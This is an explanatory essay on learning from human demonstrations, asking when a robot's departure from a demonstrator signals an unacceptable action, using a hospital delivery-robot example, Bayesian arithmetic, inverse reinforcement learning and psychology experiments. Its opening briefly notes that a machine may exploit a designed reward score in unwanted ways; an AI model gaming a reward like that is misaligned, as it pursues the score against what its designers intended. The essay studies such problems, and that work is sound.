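# When does departing from a human demonstrator show that an action is unacceptable?

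## What does it mean to depart from a demonstrator, and why might it be harmless?

In learning from demonstrations, a machine learns a task from examples of it being done. The person or system that supplies the examples is the demonstrator. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains why engineers choose this method. Writing down the right action for every situation is often infeasible. A numerical score for good behaviour is hard to design, and a machine may exploit it in ways nobody wanted. Trial and error can be expensive or dangerous. Showing the machine what to do is often easier, but a demonstration records what the demonstrator did, and rarely what else would have been acceptable.

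A divergence is a difference between what the learner does or proposes and what the demonstrator did or would probably do. It is sometimes a warning sign, but how reliable it is depends on why the demonstrator acted as he or she did.

Suppose a hospital delivery robot is carrying a tray and finds a bed, with a patient in it, blocking part of the corridor. The robot can pass on the left, pass on the right, take another corridor or wait, and all of these are fine. It can also lift the tray over the patient or push the bed out of the way, but neither is acceptable. A nurse demonstrates the job ten times, passing left five times, right three times and taking the other corridor twice.

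The blocked corridor is a situation, which textbooks call a "state" and write as s, and passing left is an action, a. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a robot in *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, goes left, down, right or up with probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 in one place and with quite different probabilities in the next. Counting the nurse's choices gives a crude policy for the blocked corridor: 0.5 for left, 0.3 for right, 0.2 for the other corridor, and zero for everything else.

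A reward function is a numerical score for actions or outcomes that an observer assumes the demonstrator is pursuing. Suppose it awards 10 points for a delivered tray, takes off 1 for each minute and takes off 1,000 for an injured patient. The action value, Q(s,a), is the total future reward expected after taking action a in situation s and then acting well:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Here r(s,a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, V(s′) is the highest average total reward obtainable from there, E means "on average", and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, passing left in one minute has a value of 9, waiting two minutes and then passing has a value of 7, and pushing the bed past in one minute, with a one-in-twenty chance of injury, has a value of −41.

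### Copying what someone did, or working out what they wanted

The direct way to use the nurse's ten runs is to copy them. An engineer collects pairs of situations and actions, chooses a form for the policy, such as a neural network, and adjusts it until its predicted actions closely match the demonstrated ones. Gammelli and colleagues call this behaviour cloning and use "imitation learning" for every method that learns from an expert. Others, such as Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, use "imitation learning" only for copying, which is handier when contrasting copying with other ways of learning from an expert. A well-known weakness of copying is that small errors carry the robot into situations the demonstrator never met, where it has no example to follow.

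Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the demonstrator's goals from the observed behaviour, in the form of a reward function, and then looks for a policy that scores well on it. The textbook's example is a robot learning to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. A robot that copies the expert may learn to turn right at a particular junction, but it has nothing to copy at a junction the expert never visited. A robot that infers goals may learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and can then take a street the expert never used. Taking that street departs from the demonstrations, but it may be just what the expert would have wanted. However, many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, so the inference needs further assumptions.

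### The acceptable set

The acceptable set is all the actions that would be fine in a given situation, whether or not the demonstrator ever takes them. Neither method has a term for this set. For the blocked corridor, it contains four actions, and the nurse's demonstrations cover three of them.

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, state the same idea for questions and answers. If r(x,y) is 1 when y is a correct answer to question x and 0 otherwise, the set of correct answers is {y : r(x,y) = 1}. A mathematics question may have millions of valid solutions that differ in method, wording or punctuation, while a training example shows only one.

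In medicine, how acceptable an action is can be a matter of degree. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, note that different doses of a drug may keep patients alive about equally well while differing in side effects, so they train a system to return a set of near-equivalent treatments and let the clinician choose. The formal idea goes back to Fard and Pineau, in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (2014). Admitting every action whose Q value is close to the best can go wrong, because Q values are calculated on the assumption that the agent acts well afterwards, and an agent free to pick any admitted action may not. For example, waiting once delays the robot's tray by two minutes, but if the robot waits every time it has the choice, the tray never arrives. Fard and Pineau therefore judge a set of actions by the worst sequence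 of choices it permits.

Even under that strict test, real menus often include more than one action. Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, modelled treatment for high blood pressure in American adults. They allowed a loss of at most 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years (about eleven days of full health) under every forecast they considered plausible, however patients and doctors chose from the menu over time. Of roughly 32 million adults with several admissible treatments, 93.6% still had alternatives. These outcomes are simulated and depend on the disease model, but a machine that watched one doctor prescribe one drug to each of these patients would see few of the acceptable treatments.

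### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The easiest task for a learner is to produce one acceptable action. A robot that always passes on the left can do this, at least while the left side is clear. Recovering the whole set of acceptable actions is harder because the robot must also learn that waiting is acceptable. Recognising unacceptable actions is a different task, in which the robot must reject a proposal to push the bed without also rejecting waiting. A learner's success at producing good actions is therefore no evidence that it can recognise bad ones.

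Learning theory has a precise version of this point. Imagine an endless numbered menu on which either every item is acceptable or every item but one is. A learner sees the acceptable items one at a time, in any order, and each appears eventually. If the learner keeps proposing higher numbers, it will eventually pass the bad item, if there is one, and propose only acceptable items from then on. But no method can guarantee that it will eventually settle on the right answer to whether the menu contains a bad item. At every stage some items are still missing, and the learner can't tell whether one of them is bad or just has not appeared yet.

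The general results follow the same pattern. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) showed that a learner can eventually produce only valid new items for any countable list of infinite candidate sets, although identifying the true set is usually impossible. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025), motivated by false statements from chatbots, examined whether a learner can recognise invalid items. It proved that detection from correct examples alone is possible exactly when identification is, which is rarely. If the learner also gets examples that someone has labelled as wrong, detection becomes possible for every countable list.

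Staying valid can also reduce variety. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) describes how Kleinberg and Mullainathan's procedure uses increasingly restrictive sets, and so may end up producing a very narrow part of what is allowed. Similarly, the robot that only passes left acts validly but omits other allowed actions.

The theorems apply only partly to the nurse. They assume that every acceptable item will eventually appear, which is false if waiting is acceptable but the nurse never waits. They also make learning harder than it is in the nurse's case, because they give the learner no information about how the examples were chosen, whereas people know a good deal about how nurses choose. Any judgment about an action the nurse never took has to draw on knowledge of that kind.

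### Flags and false alarms

A flag is a signal, raised because of divergence, that an action may be unacceptable. The simplest flagging rule is "never seen, so unacceptable", and this is how it fares in the corridor:

| Action | Times the nurse took it | Acceptable? | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass left | 5 | Yes | No flag |
| Pass right | 3 | Yes | No flag |
| Take the other corridor | 2 | Yes | No flag |
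| Wait | 0 | Yes | Flag (false alarm) |
| Lift the tray over the patient | 0 | No | Flag (correct) |
| Push the bed | 0 | No | Flag (correct) |

A false alarm is a flag on an acceptable action, and a missed alarm is an unacceptable action that isn't flagged. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are unacceptable, which is two out of three here.

The precision of two thirds depends on how the designer drew up the list of actions. If "wait" is split into waiting ten, twenty and thirty seconds, the same rule raises five flags, of which two are correct. Precision falls to 40%, though nothing in the corridor has changed. An action usually has many harmless variations, so a rule that flags everything unseen can do much worse than it does in this small example.

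The table has no missed alarms only because the nurse never did anything wrong and the actions are clearly separate. If the nurse had once pushed the bed, the rule would have allowed pushing it. In continuous space, averaging demonstrations is another danger. *Addressing Ambiguity in Imitation Learning through Product of Experts based Negative Feedback* (Bateman, Tyrrell and Zhu, 2026) gives the example of two successful paths to a goal, one on each side of an obstacle. A learner that averages them steers into the obstacle. Similarly, the bed is halfway between the nurse's left-hand and right-hand paths, so a monitor that measured distance from the average path would not flag driving into the bed.

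### Why an acceptable action goes unseen

Half a dozen things could explain why the nurse never waited, and none of them would make waiting wrong. One is chance, since a nurse who waits one time in ten, independently each time, has about a 35% chance of never waiting in ten demonstrations.

Habit can also keep a demonstrator from choosing a better action. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, gave 17 expert and 17 novice players positions that contained a familiar-looking move and, elsewhere on the board, a better one. In the position where the familiar move was good but not the best, 8 of the 17 experts played it, as did 8 of the 17 novices. In the three positions where it was a blunder, every expert avoided it. Although four positions are a small sample, in these the familiar pattern kept nearly half the experts from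 a better move without leading any of them into a blunder. An observer could not have concluded from the experts' choices alone that the moves they passed over were bad.

Haste seems to narrow behaviour too. Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, had 99 people choose repeatedly among four options with unknown payoffs, sometimes with only 400 milliseconds per choice. Under time pressure, the odds of repeating the previous choice were about 1.4 times as high, and choices were somewhat less varied. Earlier studies disagree about whether pressure makes people more or less exploratory, and pressing keys for points is very different from working on a hospital ward. Still, a nurse demonstrating at the end of a shift could plausibly show fewer of the options than a rested one.

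People also pass over options because they do not know about them, or because something, such as temptation, keeps them from choosing what they prefer. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a model that allows for false beliefs and temptation when it infers preferences. In one case, a simulated diner ends up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. The model assigns a probability of 0.59 to the diner preferring the café, because the routes look like those of someone who sets out for the café and gives in on the way. An observer who only counted visits would wrongly conclude that the diner prefers the doughnut shop.

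Sometimes the observer assumes the wrong goal. Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, tracked drivers around Minneapolis and St Paul by GPS for 8 to 13 weeks. Only about 34% of all trips, and 13.5% of commuting trips, followed the fastest route exactly. On about half of all trips, the chosen route was less than 30 seconds slower than the fastest, and Zhu and Levinson suggest ordinary motives for longer detours, such as dropping off a child or stopping for coffee. An observer who assumed that drivers want only to save time would count most of the trips as mistakes. Similarly, a nurse might avoid waiting because another patient needs attention, a reason that doesn't apply to the robot.

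A robot may also depart from a demonstrator because their bodies or skills differ. Roboticists speak of the correspondence problem, which *Hand2Robot* (2026) describes as translating observed behaviour into actions that have corresponding effects with a different body. Some human hand motions have no feasible robot version, according to the survey *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026). Similarly, a robot too wide for the gap on the left has to depart from the nurse's favourite route. The demonstrator can also be the less capable one, as with people who need an assistive robot because they cannot do the task well themselves.

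### When the departure is better

A departure may even be better than anything the demonstrator showed. Li and colleagues studied people who steer a robot arm with a joystick that controls only some directions of movement at a time. The operators know where the arm should go, but they have to keep switching modes, so their demonstrations are slow and jerky. The arm can move in all directions at once, so it may be able to move faster and more smoothly than they showed.

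One method does not use the operators' actions. It learns from the demonstrations how close each position is to the goal, then rewards the robot for getting closer. For positions no operator visited, it interpolates between positions it can already score with confidence. On a real pick-and-place task, a robot that copied the operators took 100 seconds, while one trained with this method took 12. The second robot was faster because it moved in ways the operators had no means of demonstrating.

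That result assumes that the operators were trying to reach the goal and that the joystick, rather than anything they cared about, determined how they got there. The same assumption would be dangerous in the hospital corridor, because the quickest way past the bed may well be to lift the tray over the patient, even though the nurse had a reason for never doing so.

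## What does it tell us that the demonstrator never took an action?

An observer's notes show that, on ten occasions, the nurse never lifted the tray over the patient and never waited until the bed moved. How strongly each absence suggests that the action is unacceptable depends on how often the nurse would have taken it if it were acceptable.

### The arithmetic of absence

Suppose the nurse chooses evenly among k acceptable actions, independently on each run, and never takes an unacceptable one. On any one run, a given acceptable action has a chance of 1/k of turning up. The chance that it is missing from all n demonstrations is therefore

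(1 − 1/k)^n

An unacceptable action is certain to be missing. To weigh these two explanations, the observer starts with the odds that the action is unacceptable, meaning the probability that it is unacceptable divided by the probability that it is fine. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × 1 / (1 − 1/k)^n

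Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that waiting is unacceptable, which is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If waiting is fine, it is one of four acceptable actions (k = 4), and the chance of never seeing it in ten runs is 0.75^10, or about 5.6%. If the demonstrator never waits in ten runs, the odds that waiting is unacceptable rise by a factor of 17.8, to about 4.4, a probability of 82%.

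Waiting is in fact fine, so the observer has become fairly confident of something false. The error comes from assuming that a nurse who may wait will do so a quarter of the time, not from the arithmetic. If a busy nurse would wait on only 1% of runs when waiting is acceptable, the chance of seeing no waiting in ten runs is 0.99^10, or about 90%. The odds that waiting is unacceptable then rise by a factor of only 1.1, which takes the probability from 20% to 22%. To become 95% sure that waiting is unacceptable, the observer would need 16 runs without it under the first assumption and 431 under the second.

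The observer usually doesn't know how the nurse divides the runs among the four acceptable actions, but can allow for this by treating every possible division as equally likely beforehand. The share q of runs that goes to waiting then has probability density 3(1 − q)². Averaging (1 − q)^n over this density gives a chance of 3/(n + 3) that waiting never appears in n runs, which is 23% for ten runs.

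| Share of runs on which the nurse would wait, if waiting is fine | Chance of no waiting in ten runs | Resulting probability that waiting is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.6% | 82% |
| 10% | 35% | 42% |
| 1% | 90% | 22% |
| Unknown, every division equally likely | 23% | 52% |

The gap between the first and last rows widens quickly as the record gets longer. After a hundred runs without waiting, an observer who assumes even choice multiplies the odds by about three trillion, while one who treats the shares as unknown multiplies them by 34. Nearly all the apparent strength of a long record therefore comes from assuming even choice.

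The result also depends on how the designer lists the actions, as the precision of the flagging rule did. If the designer again splits waiting into three lengths, they are either all fine or all wrong. If they are fine, there are six acceptable actions, and a nurse who chose evenly among them would wait half the time. The chance of seeing no waiting in ten runs then falls to 1 in 1,024, and the observer ends up more than 99% sure that waiting is wrong, on the same evidence as before.

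The formula also assumes that the nurse never does anything unacceptable. Suppose the nurse takes a given action on a share e of runs if it is unacceptable, and on a share q if it is fine. Then not seeing it in n runs multiplies the odds that it is unacceptable by ((1 − e)/(1 − q))^n. When e equals q, that factor is 1, so the action's absence is no evidence that it is unacceptable. This can happen when the nurse would rarely take the action even if it were fine.

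### Why a count cannot separate waiting from lifting the tray

Suppose the observer considers waiting and lifting the tray over the patient separately, and assumes that the nurse would do each on a quarter of runs if it were acceptable. The nurse did neither, so the odds that the action is unacceptable are multiplied by 17.8 in both cases. An observer who starts out thinking the two actions equally likely to be unacceptable will still think so, however many more runs the nurse completes without doing either.

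A sensible observer would start with different opinions of the two actions. Suppose the observer initially thinks lifting the tray is 95% likely to be unacceptable and waiting is 2% likely to be. After ten runs these probabilities become 99.7% and 27%. The odds that lifting the tray is unacceptable were about 930 times the odds for waiting before the first run, and they still are after the tenth, so the difference between the two judgments comes from the observer's starting opinions.

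An observer needs other evidence to tell the two actions apart. That evidence may come from features that an action shares with others. The nurse may stop for closing doors and passing trolleys elsewhere in the hospital, which suggests that standing still with a tray is harmless, but may never carry anything over a person in any ward. The evidence may also come from the reward. Under the scores used earlier, waiting loses a couple of points and an injured patient loses a thousand, so an observer who knew those scores could tell the actions apart without counting anything. An observer without the scores would first have to infer them by inverse reinforcement learning.

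### Drawn from the acceptable set, or only labelled acceptable

The absence formula is a special case of what psychologists call the size principle. Let h be a candidate for the acceptable set, and |h| the number of actions in it. If the examples come evenly and independently from the true set, the probability of a particular series of n examples is

(1/|h|)^n

as long as h contains all of them, and zero otherwise. A smaller set that still covers the examples therefore gains on a larger one, and its advantage multiplies with each new example. In the corridor, the set without waiting has three members and the set with waiting has four. Ten runs favour the smaller by (4/3)^10, which is the same 17.8 as before. If waiting were fine, it would be something of a coincidence that all ten runs fell among the other three actions.

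The principle also applies to quantities. Suppose the nurse always passes between 40 and 60 centimetres from the bed. One hypothesis is that only this range is acceptable, and another is that anything from 30 to 70 is. The second range is twice as wide, so two runs favour the first hypothesis by a factor of 4 and ten runs by a factor of 1,024. More widely spread examples are weaker evidence against going a given distance outside their range. If the runs had covered 40 to 80 centimetres, ten of them would count against an extra 20 centimetres by a factor of only about 58.

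This depends on how the examples were chosen. Suppose the robot picks actions at random from a list and the nurse says "fine" or "not fine" to each. It tries passing left five times, passing right three times and the other corridor twice, and the nurse approves every one. The record of approved actions is identical to the record of demonstrations. But the robot's random picks would have been just as likely whether or not waiting was acceptable, so the observer should still think there is a 20% chance that waiting is unacceptable. Drawing examples from the acceptable set is called strong sampling, and drawing them some other way and then labelling them acceptable is called weak sampling.

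A nurse at work fits neither description well. The nurse's actions are all acceptable, but the nurse chooses them by routine, and the routine may well be the same whether or not waiting is allowed. If so, the runs provide no more information about waiting than the robot's random picks did. Suppose instead that each run is equally likely to be a draw from the acceptable set or a random pick, from the six listed actions, that the nurse then approves. Ten runs then multiply the odds that waiting is unacceptable by 6.2, which brings the probability to 61%.

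People seem to be somewhat sensitive to this difference. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, tested it with problems in which people learn that some things have a property and judge what else has it. They followed the size principle more often when the problem made strong sampling explicit than when sampling was weak or unspecified, but even then not consistently. So the size principle is better at describing what a reasoner should conclude from a known source of examples than at predicting what a given person will conclude. Someone who only watches a nurse usually isn't told how the examples were sampled.

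### When the demonstrator is a teacher

A teacher chooses examples for the sake of what the learner will conclude from them, which can make an omission much more telling. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, describe this with a pair of linked rules. The learner weighs each hypothesis by how likely a helpful teacher would be to give this lesson if the hypothesis were true. The teacher favours lessons that raise the learner's belief in the true hypothesis. In symbols, with h for a hypothesis and d for the lesson:

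P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P_learner(h)

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Each rule refers to the other, so we start with a learner who infers nothing from the teacher's choice, then apply the rules in turn.

Suppose a nurse can give a lesson that shows only passing the bed, or one that shows both passing and waiting, and the learner starts out 50% sure that waiting is fine. A learner who reads nothing into the choice of lesson stays at 50% after seeing only passing. If waiting is wrong, the nurse can only show passing. If waiting is fine, the shorter lesson leaves the learner 50% sure of the truth and the longer one makes the learner 100% sure, so a nurse who chooses in proportion to these probabilities gives the longer lesson two times in three. A learner who knows this and sees only passing puts the probability that waiting is wrong at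 75%. A second round of the same reasoning raises it to 83%, and a third raises it to 88%, which would take several ordinary runs to reach.

Bonawitz and colleagues tested the idea on 85 children aged four to six in a science museum. They built a plastic-pipe toy with four functions: one tube squeaked when pulled, a hidden button worked a light, a pad played notes, and a pair of tubes contained a mirror that reversed the child's face. In one group, the experimenter said she would show the child how the toy worked, made it squeak, and said this was how it worked. A second group got the same lesson, but the experimenter then broke off, saying she had to go and write something down. With a third group, she claimed she had just found the toy, then made it squeak as if by accident. She showed a fourth group none of the functions. She then invited every child to play with the toy and figure out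 how it worked.

| What the child saw | Average playing time | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found, out of 3 | Share of time spent on the squeaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete lesson | 119 seconds | 4.0 | 0.72 | 68% |
| Interrupted lesson | 180 seconds | 5.3 | 1.30 | 53% |
| Apparent accident | 133 seconds | 5.9 | 1.20 | 38% |
| No demonstration | 206 seconds | 6.2 | 1.15 | not measured |

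The children who got the complete lesson explored less and found less. Obedience might explain part of this, since a child may take a lesson as a hint about what to play with. But the children whose lesson was interrupted heard the same words and the same squeak, without any sign that the teacher had finished, and they found almost twice as many of the other functions.

A second experiment, with 64 children, distinguished teaching from merely acting on purpose. Some children got the lesson directly, while others watched the experimenter give it to another child or to their own parent. A fourth group saw her walk to another table, say aloud that she liked making her toy squeak, and make it squeak twice. On average, children found 0.50 of the three other functions when taught directly, 0.75 after watching another child's lesson, 1.31 after watching a parent's lesson, and 1.00 after watching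 the experimenter act without teaching. Playing time did not differ reliably this time. Bonawitz and colleagues concede that children may have paid less attention to a familiar parent than to an unfamiliar child, although both groups learned the squeak equally well.

The direct lesson thus had much the same effect on a new set of children, though the same laboratory ran both experiments. The results support the direction of the model's predictions but do not test its exact probabilities. The children were also wrong about the toy, which had three more functions that the experimenter was concealing. They reasonably inferred that someone who looked like a helpful and well-informed teacher had shown them everything it did, and so they missed the other functions.

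Under the model, a good teacher chooses what to show based on what the learner already believes, which is why the children learned so little from a lesson meant for a parent. A nurse training a new colleague would hardly bother to demonstrate that one may stop and wait, because any adult knows it. A robot that watches and treats the demonstration as a lesson for itself will take the omission as a sign that stopping to wait is forbidden.

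### What people assume about cases the rules leave out

The same gap appears when people learn from stated rules, since no list of rules covers everything. A closure principle is a rule for the remaining cases. Natural liberty allows any action the rules don't mention, while residual prohibition forbids it. Shaun Nichols and Gerald Gaus found that people use both principles, depending on which kind of rule they have just learned.

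Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, ran a series of online experiments. People who learned prohibitions tended to infer natural liberty, and people who learned permissions tended to infer residual prohibition. In two of the studies, with 114 and 49 participants, the answers of people who had learned permissions did not differ significantly from chance. But a later study, with 93 participants, found a large difference between the two groups. Some participants explained, much as the teaching model would predict, that if a place were off limits, there would have been a rule about it. *Unspoken Rules* (2018), the pair's follow-up, reports the same pattern across several experiments. People who had learned one prohibition and one permission still leaned towards liberty, but less so when the new action might do harm.

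*Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with 80 adults. Everyone read about mice on a farm with four coloured barns and a rule book containing only two rules. For half the participants, the rules allowed mice to visit the red barn and the yellow barn. For the other half, they forbade those visits. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 6, how permissible it was for a mouse to visit the green barn, which neither rule book mentioned. The average was 1.93 after two permissions and 5.74 after two prohibitions. Nichols was one of the researchers here as well, so this successful repetition was not independent.

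To test duties, the study had forty more adults read that mice *must* visit the red and yellow barns. They tended to reject the idea that the green barn was forbidden, with an average of 2.68 on the same scale. Among children aged four to six, however, 23 of the 33 who heard about duties said that going into the green barn was not okay. So did 23 of the 34 who heard two permissions, though that result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. After two prohibitions, 25 of 35 said it was okay, and older children were more likely to say so. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), with 115 adults and 120 children of the same ages, likewise found that children who had learned prohibitions remained restrictive about new actions until about the age of five. Children apparently take some time to develop the permissive reading of a list of prohibitions that seems so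 natural to adults.

A demonstration is much weaker evidence than a written permission that the alternatives are forbidden. Ten demonstrations do look more like a list of permissions than a list of prohibitions, because each one shows something that is allowed, and if we treated them as such a list, residual prohibition would apply and waiting would be forbidden. But there is little point in writing "mice are allowed to visit the red barn" in a rule book if mice may go anywhere, so the written rule suggests that other barns are closed. A nurse who passes on the left has a reason to do so even if every other route is open, because the tray has to get to the patient.

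Natural liberty can work well for a robot when people are around to object. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that treats an action as allowed unless something explicitly forbids it. When a person stops the robot from throwing an object away, it records the prohibition and looks for a general rule that would cover it, such as a ban on throwing away owned objects. People can also tell the robot that an action is allowed, which narrows any rule that had forbidden it. In one demonstration, the robot learned from one person not to discard an object and then refused another person's request to discard it. A robot that has only the nurse's ten runs has no prohibitions to generalise from, so natural liberty would let it lift the tray over the patient. Residual prohibition would forbid both that and waiting.

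### Narrow rules from few examples

The size principle can also determine how widely people apply a prohibition. Many moral rules forbid causing a harm but not failing to prevent it. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argued in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) that children could learn this distinction from little evidence, without an inborn moral grammar or a special role for emotion. A rule against causing an outcome covers fewer possible violations than a rule that also forbids letting it happen. If every violation a child hears about is a case of someone causing the outcome, the narrower rule explains those violations better, just as the smaller set of corridor actions did.

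*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the research, describes experiments in which participants saw examples of actions that broke an unknown rule by causing some outcome, and then judged new cases. They extended the rule to other actions with similar outcomes, but not to cases in which someone had merely failed to prevent such an outcome.

It is less clear that the size principle produces this. People in those experiments inferred the narrow rule from a single example, as Ayars and Nichols (2017) point out in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*. The size principle is weak after one example. If the broad rule covers twice as many kinds of violation as the narrow one, one example only doubles the odds of the narrow rule, raising someone's confidence in it from 50% to 67%. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people expect a new rule to be about actions because most of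 the rules they have learned were. The result would then depend mainly on people's prior beliefs, which also separated waiting from lifting the tray.

Whichever explanation is right, observers tend to draw opposite conclusions about an unseen action from examples of bad conduct and examples of good conduct. A learner who prefers narrow rules infers a narrow prohibition from examples of what not to do, and so usually treats the unseen action as allowed. If the examples show what to do, the same learner infers a narrow permission and treats the action as forbidden. So the verdict on waiting can depend on whether the robot's teacher showed it good deliveries or bad ones.

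### One person's habit, or everyone's rule

The observer must decide whether the nurse avoids waiting because it is wrong or for some private reason. Watching several people can help, because a rule applies to all of them while their tastes differ. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, studied how people make this distinction. They asked 200 Americans to judge two short illustrated stories. In one, a diner could return a tray or leave it on the table. In the other, a walker could drop some crumpled paper or keep it. In each story, a bystander saw what happened and could object or say nothing.

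About 50 participants per story rated how likely it was that a norm existed, given different actions by the characters. Ratings rose when the diner or the walker complied and fell when they didn't. They rose again when the bystander objected to the violation. Tan and Ong compared these ratings with several models that used other participants' estimates as inputs. The model in which a norm affects both what people want and what they do had an average correlation of 0.94 with the ratings across the two stories. A model with norms but no desires had correlations of only 0.38 for the tray story and 0.46 for the litter story.

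The evidence for that model is mixed. In the tray story, a model with desires but no norms matched the ratings as well as the full model, and two simpler models with both desires and norms did better. Many participants were also sure from the start that the norm existed, so their belief in it had little room to rise. The study didn't test what people conclude from an action that never occurs. It does show that people use one person's reaction to interpret another's behaviour, and a count of the nurse's runs leaves out such reactions. For example, a colleague scolding someone for blocking the corridor while waiting is direct evidence that waiting is frowned on, while a colleague walking past without comment is some evidence that it isn't.

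Ten runs by different nurses can be stronger evidence than ten runs by one nurse. Suppose every nurse has one favourite among the four acceptable actions and always chooses it. Ten runs by one nurse then reveal only one choice. If waiting is acceptable, there is a 75% chance that this nurse's favourite is something else, so never seeing the nurse wait raises the probability that waiting is unacceptable only from 20% to 25%. If ten nurses who formed their habits separately do one run each and none of them waits, the probability goes back up to 82%. But if all ten trained under the same supervisor, they may share a habit for reasons unrelated to whether waiting is acceptable, and the probability falls back towards 25%.

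### Was the nurse trying to show everything?

On an ordinary shift, then, how strongly a missing action counts as evidence against it depends on how evenly people use the options open to them. In a lesson, this can stop mattering, because a nurse who sets out to show every acceptable way past the bed has a reason to include even those he or she hardly ever uses. The evidence then depends on the chance that the nurse would leave out an acceptable one. If that chance is one in ten for waiting, a single lesson without it multiplies the odds that waiting is unacceptable by 10, raising the probability from 20% to 71%. Repeating the lesson adds little, because whatever made the nurse overlook waiting the first time will probably do so again. If waiting seems so obvious that the nurse would skip it half the time, the same lesson raises the probability only to 33%.

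We therefore need to know what the nurse was trying to teach, not just that the nurse was teaching. The experimenter with the toy told children that she was showing them how it worked, which implies that there was nothing more to see. A nurse who shows a robot how to deliver a tray has a different aim, which a few clear, successful deliveries are enough to achieve. A good teacher would have no reason to stand still behind a bed during one of them.

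## What can inverse reinforcement learning say about actions nobody demonstrated?

In its original form, inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the nurse is optimal and always takes an action with the highest value available in that situation. An action the nurse never took can therefore be no better than the one the nurse chose in the same situation, but it could be worse by any amount.

### What optimality rules out

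Suppose the nurse takes action a* in situation s. If the nurse is optimal, then for every alternative a

Q(s,a*) ≥ Q(s,a)

The sign means "at least as high as", so an alternative may have the same value. The nurse passed left, passed right and took the other corridor. An observer who assumes the nurse acts optimally must conclude that these three actions tie for best, and waiting could tie with them too.

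Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. When the reward depends only on the situation, their condition has a simple form, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, derives in a few lines. The value of an action is the reward for being in s plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads. The nurse gets the reward for being in s whatever he or she does next, so it cancels from both sides, leaving

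Σ P(s′|s,a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Here P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads to situation s′, V(s′) is the total reward the nurse can expect from s′ onward, and the sum runs over all possible next situations. This means the nurse's action must lead, on average, to situations at least as good as any alternative would.

A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, because both sides are then zero, so no demonstration can exclude it. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that every policy is optimal under that reward. Pushing the bed would therefore be as good as passing on the left.

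### Four rewards that fit the same ten runs

More plausible rewards also fit the nurse's runs but differ on everything else. In the table below, γ is 1, and lifting the tray and pushing the bed each carry a one-in-twenty chance of injury.

| Reward function | Value of passing left, passing right or taking the other corridor | Value of waiting | Value of lifting the tray or pushing the bed |
|---|---|---|---|
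| 10 for a delivery, −1,000 for an injury | 10 | 10 | −40 |
| The same, plus −100 for standing still in a corridor | 10 | −90 | −40 |
| 10 for a delivery and nothing else | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The nurse's behavior is optimal under all four reward functions. Waiting ties for best if there is no penalty for standing still, but it is the worst thing the nurse could do if the penalty is 100 points. A thousand more runs of the same kind would not help the observer decide which reward function is right, because they would satisfy the same inequalities.

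An observer could learn more by making an assumption about how the nurse chooses among tied actions. If the nurse chose among them with equal probability, ten runs without waiting would favour the reward that penalises standing still over the one that doesn't by a factor of 17.8, as in the absence formula. But optimality alone gives no reason to expect equal probabilities, because a nurse who always passes on the left out of habit is just as optimal as one who varies.

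The feasible reward set is the set of all rewards that fit the observed behaviour. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, in *Offline Inverse RL*, describe a recent move towards estimating this whole set and postponing the choice of a single reward. An observer who keeps the whole set can check whether an action is optimal under all, some or none of its rewards. Waiting and pushing the bed are each optimal under some but not all of them. Allowing for some randomness in the demonstrator's choices doesn't remove the ambiguity. Lazzati and Metelli's *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) considers three common models of how demonstrators behave, only one of which assumes strict optimality, and under each model many rewards fit the same behaviour.

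### Choosing one reward from the set

A robot that has to act usually needs a single reward, and the common ways of choosing one tend to make undemonstrated actions look bad. Ng and Russell suggest picking the reward that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from other policies. In the corridor, suppose we measure that separation as the gap in value between the nurse's actions and the best alternative. If there is no penalty for standing still, the gap is zero, because waiting ties with what the nurse did. If the penalty is 100 points, the best alternative is worth −40 and the gap is 50. The rule therefore selects the reward that heavily penalises waiting, although the nurse's behaviour provides no evidence for that penalty. There is a good reason for the rule, since it excludes useless rewards such as zero everywhere, but it does so by treating what the nurse didn't do as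 worse.

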